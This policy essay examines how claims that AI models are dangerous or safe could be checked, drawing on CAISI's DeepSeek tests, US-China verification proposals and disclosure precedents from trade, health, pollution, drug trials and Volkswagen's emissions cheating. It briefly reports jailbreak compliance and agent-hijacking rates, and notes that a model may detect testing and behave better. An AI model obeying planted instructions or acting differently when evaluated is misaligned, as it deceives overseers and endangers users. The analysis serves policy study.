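The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. Every AI supplier has that ability, so it explains why the Pentagon might worry about suppliers in general but not why it designated Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. For now, a company in Anthropic's position could win or lose on much the same facts, depending on which law an official invokes.

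### Official evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI also publishes tests of foreign models, which can serve as claims that a rival country's models are dangerous. In September 2025 it published results comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers.

| What CAISI compared | Result |
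|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, and American models with 8% |
| Resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions for an AI agent | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey |
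| Cost for similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best |

Lutnick presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI belongs to his department, which also promotes American technology abroad and so clearly has a strategic interest in the claim. But this claim is far easier to check than the one in his June letter, because CAISI named the harms, the tests and the models it used for comparison, and anyone can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat much of the work.

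Of these results, the hijacking figure matters most, because the victims would be ordinary users who had done nothing wrong. The jailbreak figure is less relevant to the threat from determined criminals, who can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. The hacking scores weaken one claim of danger, since a less skilled model is less useful to attackers, but they do support the claim that American developers were ahead.

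The comparison may be unfair because companies often add filters to the models they host, and a downloaded model lacks them. CAISI could reply that many businesses run downloaded models without such filters, so its tests reflect how the models would behave for those businesses. The fairest comparison is with gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model that was among the American models CAISI used. The cost result depends heavily on which American model the testers chose and on prices that change within months.

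Uneven disclosure is a more serious problem. CAISI published detailed scores for DeepSeek, but the public learned its opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from a brief phrase in a post by Anthropic. A CAISI table comparing Mythos with Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5 would have been the natural support for an official's claim that no other model matched Mythos. Lawmakers could require CAISI to publish the same measurements for every model that the government restricts or warns against, foreign or American, which would make it harder for officials to pick tests that suit a policy.

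### Claims between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks.

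Such a channel should work best where the two governments want the same thing. Neither wants runaway AI agents attacking banks in both countries, so each has reason to send honest warnings and to believe the other's. A government that says it has slowed its AI development is much less credible, because it gains if its rival relaxes. Claims about which country leads in AI are also less credible, because American or Chinese officials who want to move faster can exaggerate the other country's progress, and the public in either country can't check what they say.

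*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features built into the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. The layers are largely independent, so a country that defeats one still has to get past the others.

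If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. But a country could put its chips in a secret data center where nobody had installed monitoring devices or checked the chips. Only the three layers that depend on people would then be left, and the chance would fall to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

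This kind of system could show whether a country had tested a powerful model before putting it into wide use, or had kept its training runs below an agreed size. Both sides would then have better evidence than rumor when they argue about who is racing. The system would be much less likely to reveal a new training method that needs few chips. If China stopped a large training run, monitors could confirm that the chips were idle, but not whether China had stopped out of caution or because it was short of electricity. Baker and colleagues also warn that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat it, and that it needs protections against abuse.

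The incident channel could provide a simpler check in the meantime. Trade and health treaties already require governments to notify one another of certain restrictions and dangers, and the United States and China could agree to report AI incidents within a fixed time and in a fixed form. Each country would sometimes learn of the other's incidents independently, for example when one of the other's AI agents attacked its networks. If American officials knew of ten such incidents and China had reported nine of them, they would have some reason to believe its other reports. If China had reported only two, they would know that a lack of Chinese reports was little evidence that no incidents had occurred.

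## Evidence from disclosure duties in other fields

Governments were accusing one another of using safety as an excuse for protectionism long before the debate over AI. A country that bans foreign fish may be trying to keep out a disease or to protect its own fishing industry from competition, and exporters can't tell which from the ban alone. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had rules for such cases since 1995, and they are the closest existing parallel to an information duty for danger claims. Lawmakers have also tried disclosure duties for travel bans, pollution and drug trials, with mixed results.

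### Trade rules for food and health restrictions

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* lets each member country decide how much protection it wants for people, animals and plants. But a country that restricts trade for this purpose must base the restriction on a risk assessment. It may not guard heavily against one risk and lightly against a comparable one if the difference is arbitrary and results in a disguised restriction on trade. It also may not impose a restriction if another reasonably available measure would achieve the protection it wants and restrict trade significantly less.

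An exporting country that thinks a restriction is hurting its trade can ask the importing country for its reasons, and the importing country must give them unless the restriction follows an international standard. If the dispute depends on scientific questions, the panel should consult experts. A country may impose a restriction before it has enough evidence, but it must then look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

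### Australia's ban on Canadian salmon

In 1975 Australia banned fresh, chilled and frozen salmon from Canada to protect its fisheries from foreign diseases. Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, recounts Canada's objection that salmon sold as food did not spread salmon diseases, especially with the head and guts removed. Australian officials recommended admitting ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions in their 1995 draft report, but recommended keeping the ban in their final report a year later.

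Canada took the case to the WTO, where a panel ruled against Australia in June 1998. The WTO's Appellate Body largely agreed in October. Australia's final report covered 24 diseases, but the Appellate Body found that it mostly described possible harm without evaluating how probable that harm was. Australia could have stated the probabilities in words, and the risk did not have to reach any minimum level, but scientific uncertainty did not excuse Australia from evaluating the probabilities. The report also listed several ways to make imports safer without properly comparing how well they would work.

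The Appellate Body distinguished the level of protection a country wants from the measure it uses to achieve it. Australia had said it wanted very low but not zero risk, whereas a complete ban aims at zero. A country has to state its goal because otherwise nobody can tell whether a milder measure would achieve it. Similarly, if a developer restricts a model "out of caution" without saying how much risk it would accept, outsiders cannot tell whether a milder restriction would be enough.

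The Appellate Body relied on warning signals to decide whether the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, without trying to determine what officials were thinking. Australia admitted herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, which appeared to carry at least as much disease risk as the salmon. The gap between a total ban and fairly free entry was large, the ban had no proper risk assessment behind it, and nobody had explained why the final report reversed the draft. The original panel suspected pressure from Australian salmon producers. The Appellate Body agreed that the reversal proved nothing by itself, but held that the signals together were enough. It also rejected one of the panel's factors because it repeated another, and the same fact would have counted twice.

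| Question in the salmon case | What the Appellate Body found | The same question about a restricted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is the harm? | Australia had mostly listed possibilities | How likely is an attack if anyone can use the model? |
| How much would each measure reduce it? | Australia had named options but not properly compared them | How much would filters, vetted access or a short delay each help? |
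| Do similar risks get similar treatment? | Riskier or equally risky fish could enter | Can people freely use other models with the same ability? |
| Did the conclusion change without explanation? | The final report reversed the draft | Did an earlier plan favor a general release? |

Australia might have failed all these tests through muddle, since officials who had worried about salmon since 1975 may never have thought hard about bait. But the method still helps with a problem that most audits can't solve, because it uses documents and comparisons that outsiders can examine instead of relying on an executive's or official's word. The American order against Fable 5 in June 2026 would have set off the herring signal, because Anthropic's tests found that eight other models, which stayed on the market, could produce the same demonstration. However, WTO rules allow countries to make exceptions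 to their obligations for essential security interests, and most governments would give that reason for restricting AI.

### What happened after the ruling

In July 1999 Australia replaced the ban with quarantine requirements based on new risk assessments. To meet the demand for consistency, it also tightened the rules for several other species. Canada challenged the new rules as well. According to *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon*, an account by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), a panel upheld ten of the eleven measures in February 2000. It rejected a requirement that only "consumer-ready" salmon could leave quarantine, along with a separate ban in Tasmania that had no risk assessment behind it. The two countries settled that May.

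Taylor takes the outcome as evidence that the agreement leaves room for real health protection. That seems right for this case, since Australia lost the measure it couldn't support and kept nearly all the ones it could. But a government can also keep a measure after losing, as the European Union did with its ban on hormone-treated beef after a similar case in 1998. It accepted American tariffs that offset $116.8 million of trade a year. Its willingness to do so is some evidence that protecting its farmers was not the only motive, though they may have gained more than $116.8 million a year from the ban.

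The salmon dispute took more than three years from Canada's first formal request to the final ruling on the ban. The system also depends on governments' continued support. In December 2019 the Appellate Body became unable to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

### Travel bans during epidemics

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, contain a much faster duty. Article 43 applies when a country's health measure significantly interferes with international travel or trade, which generally means turning away people or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. The country must inform the World Health Organization (WHO) within 48 hours and supply its public health rationale and scientific information, according to WHO's *IHR Travel & Trade Measures*. The WHO shares this information with other countries and may ask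 the first country to reconsider the measure. The duty remains in force after the recent amendments to the regulations and appears in Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026).

Compliance has been poor. During the West African Ebola outbreak, the WHO advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched official websites, travel sites and news reports in early 2015 and found usable information on 187 countries. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine. Australia was among the 43, although it said its policy was not a travel ban.

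The regulations let a country go beyond the WHO's advice if it has good reasons, so not all of these 58 countries broke them. But some of the measures would have been hard to defend in writing. Afghanistan demanded a medical certificate showing that a traveler was free of Ebola, though symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus until the third day of symptoms. Iraq required one from almost everyone who had been in an affected country, but exempted holders of diplomatic passports.

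A review committee that reported to the WHO in 2016 examined whether countries had given their reasons for travel measures. By April 2015 the WHO had collected 570 reports or rumors of such measures, involving 69 countries. It judged that more than 470 of these concerned measures that did not interfere with travel, such as temperature checks. It followed up about 100, of which 41 appeared to involve measures that did interfere. When it asked countries to verify measures that seemed excessive, only 40% replied. The committee concluded that very few countries reported their measures, and that few justified or reconsidered them even when asked.

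Some governments told the WHO that the regulations didn't apply to their measures because they weren't "health-related". They had suspended flights and refused visas, which are easier than quarantine to describe as transport or immigration policy. A developer could try to avoid a duty in the same way by blaming a restriction on a shortage of computing power, so the duty should depend on what a company or government does, whatever reason it gives.

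Countries behaved similarly when COVID-19 appeared. In early February 2020, at least two-thirds of the countries that had imposed travel restrictions had not reported them to the WHO. By the end of that month, 38 countries had reported disruptive measures, according to a fact sheet by VERTIC (2020), a treaty-verification nonprofit. It is unclear how many should have reported by then. *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* found that 60% of WHO members had adopted some travel measure by the time the WHO declared an emergency on January 30, but this includes health screening, which usually delays travelers by less than a day.

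Countries that did not explain their restrictions may still have had good reasons for them. In late February 2020 the WHO itself accepted that early restrictions could sometimes give a country time to prepare. The duty to explain was meant to help other governments distinguish useful restrictions from those driven by panic or politics, but it mostly failed because governments ignored it.

The trade rules probably worked better because Canada had exports to lose, could bring a case itself and could seek permission to retaliate. The WHO can only ask countries to comply. Its review committee thought sanctions would be inappropriate and hoped countries would comply to protect their reputations, whereas Rhymer and Speare regard the lack of clear consequences as a weakness. But a WTO case would have been too slow to help during an epidemic or against the order on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days.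 A good duty for AI would need the 48-hour deadline of the health regulations and a party that, like Canada, has something to lose and can enforce the duty itself.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Statistics on disclosure duties are better for companies than for governments. The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires larger factories to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year, but it does not limit the releases. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by about 46%.

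Researchers still dispute how much of that fall was real. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure even if actual releases stay the same. A factory also stops reporting a chemical once it uses less than a set amount in a year, which makes its releases seem to drop to zero. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear 2008) calculated that this threshold could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationwide, the real fall would have been about 28%. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton 2006) compared factories' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured ones.

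Even if pollution did fall, disclosure may not have been the cause. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and some dirty production moved abroad. Nobody has comparable figures from before the inventory, because the reporting duty created the data. Still, the fall in share prices shows that investors learned something new, and a company has reason to reduce its pollution once it appears in the newspapers. The inventory probably cut pollution, but by much less than 46%.

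The inventory also counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. A factory could switch to a smaller amount of a much more toxic chemical and report an improvement. An AI developer could similarly improve its score on a published safety test while its model became more dangerous in ways the test did not cover.

### Registering drug trials

A drug trial can measure dozens of outcomes, from deaths to blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can therefore report a success for a useless drug more often than not. To prevent this, researchers now register trials and name the main outcome beforehand in a public database, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the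 US government opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

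This kind of comparison can't prove that registration caused the change. By 2000 heart patients were already getting better standard treatment, so a new drug had less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials more often compared a drug with another treatment instead of a placebo, or had different links to industry, and neither explained the drop. Their most persuasive evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. Without registration, researchers could have presented those 12 as successes, raising the success rate to at least 48%, not far below the earlier rate.

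Posting results afterward has gone less well. American law requires many trials to report results within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. The government could fine offenders more than $10,000 a day but had fined no one by then.

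Medical journals got much quicker results. In 2005 a group of leading journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials, and the number of trials in ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73% between May and October. The journals had no legal power, but researchers needed to publish in them. Large customers, insurers and stock exchanges could similarly refuse to deal with an AI developer that hadn't registered its safety tests before running them. A government that buys AI models could require registration in its contracts without passing a new law.

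### Volkswagen's emissions tests

For years Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test. The test took place in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds, so the company wrote software that recognized the pattern, along with other signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and partly off on the road.

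The International Council on Clean Transportation, a small nonprofit, exposed this while trying to show that diesel cars could be clean. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three cars during ordinary driving. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen offered regulators other explanations for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after they threatened not to approve its next models. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, and the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

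The weak point was that the company could predict how regulators would check, not the disclosure rules or the size of the possible penalties. The regulators had a clear limit, a standard unit and the power to ban sales. Random unannounced checks improved the pollution audits in Gujarat because they were harder to predict. AI tests are even easier to defeat, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better, even if no one at the company intended this. Testers need to vary their methods and compare the results with how the model behaves in ordinary use.

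The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's emissions because anyone could obtain the cars. A false claim that a withheld AI model is dangerous could last longer than Volkswagen's false assurance did, because outsiders cannot obtain the model to test it.

A company can satisfy every formal requirement and still leave a known risk in place. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while following the official procedures. One of the paper's recommendations is that companies record how and why they made their risk trade-offs. The paper also draws on aviation, where developers must document software throughout its life in enough detail for authorities to audit it. It says this has helped innovation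 by reducing uncertainty about liability, but it doesn't measure the effect.

### When disclosure changes what people do

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, is the best-known general account of why some disclosure duties work. It describes a cycle in which people receive the information when they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and choose differently because of it. The organization that disclosed the information must then notice the change and find it worthwhile to improve. If any step fails, the duty produces paperwork but no improvement. If there were four steps and each independently worked 70% of the time, the whole cycle would work only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

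Restaurant hygiene grades are the favorite example of supporters of disclosure duties. In 1998 Los Angeles County began to make restaurants post a letter grade in the window, where customers could see it before going in. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20%. But when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the data, the improvement disappeared once they accounted for a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier numbers. If the grades did little for health, supporters have lost their best example of disclosure improving safety, though the grades may still have helped people choose a restaurant.

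Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. Most people don't want to study unfamiliar choices, can't make sense of the details and receive too many disclosures to read. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked shoppers on software companies' websites and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the license agreement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think simplifying the documents doesn't solve this, because the choices themselves are complicated. They also warn that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, so it can take the place of rules that would work.

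That last warning applies to AI, where disclosure requirements have been easier to pass than binding safety standards. The rest of the argument mainly concerns ordinary consumers, hardly any of whom will read a developer's safety framework before using a chatbot. But in the Canadian case, it was enough for one motivated government with scientists and lawyers to read the quarantine report, even if Australian shoppers never did. The Midas Project likewise needed only a few people to make its complaint about OpenAI. The two books therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a disclosure that nearly everyone ignores can still work if a few people read it and are able to act on what they find.

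For an assurance claim, those few could be regulators, insurers and competitors. For a danger claim, the best candidates are those a restriction shuts out. A maker of hospital equipment that couldn't get Mythos Preview in April 2026 had a strong reason to ask whether a milder restriction would have been enough. Lawmakers could give such organizations a right like Canada's to demand reasons from the developer or government responsible, and a regulator could judge the answer. Competitors would try to use this right to learn secrets, so the detailed evidence should go to the regulator.

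### Few firms, fast change and no agreed measure of risk

Thousands of factories report to the Toxics Release Inventory, which gives researchers enough data to debate its effects, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Suppose a law takes effect and the number of frontier developers that overstate their safety drops from three out of five to none. Even if the law had no effect, so that the three cases were equally likely to fall before or after it, all three would have come before it about 8% of the time. Five companies will rarely change that sharply, and smaller changes would be even harder to distinguish from chance. Because researchers may never have convincing statistics, lawmakers will have to judge AI disclosure rules by individual cases, as in the salmon dispute.

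The small number of AI developers also makes oversight easier. A regulator could permanently assign a few experts to each of five developers, whereas it can't send chemists to every factory each month. It could also investigate every important restriction instead of a random sample. Close attention alone isn't enough, though, because existing transparency scores show that AI companies watched this closely can still differ widely in what they reveal.

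Annual reports suit factories, but for much of AI they would be out of date. The provisional measures in the trade agreement are a better template. A developer could restrict a model at once, tell a regulator within 48 hours what it feared and which milder measures it had considered, and supply fuller evidence within, for instance, 60 days. It would have to review the restriction at fixed intervals, since a rival's release can make the restriction pointless. Lawmakers probably shouldn't force a company to release a model if it misses the deadline, because the danger may be real. The regulator could instead announce that the company had not supported its claim and fine it for the missing documents.

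The lack of an agreed measure of risk is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Measuring chemicals in pounds and nitrogen oxides in grams made reporting simple, but it did not prevent cheating or reductions that existed only on paper. Each registered trial has its own measure of success, which researchers name in advance, and a developer could do the same for a safety test today. The Appellate Body didn't need a unit of risk to see that Australia treated salmon more strictly than fish that were at least as risky. A regulator could likewise compare two AI models by giving both the same test, even if nobody could turn the results into a probability of disaster.

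AI has nothing like the international standards behind the trade agreement. A country that follows such a standard doesn't have to defend each restriction from scratch, which saves both sides effort and leaves more time for unusual cases. The draft scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic and its partners published in 2026 is a start, but the companies that wrote it would also be subject to it. If the standard came from them alone, it could shield the claims that outsiders most need to check.

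None of these fields offers a good precedent for leadership claims, in which a developer or government says it must stay ahead because it is more careful than its rivals. Australia never argued that it had to sell more salmon than Canada because it was more careful about disease, and a drug company cannot skip a trial by arguing that a rival would run a worse one. Lawmakers who want evidence for leadership claims will have to design a new disclosure duty.
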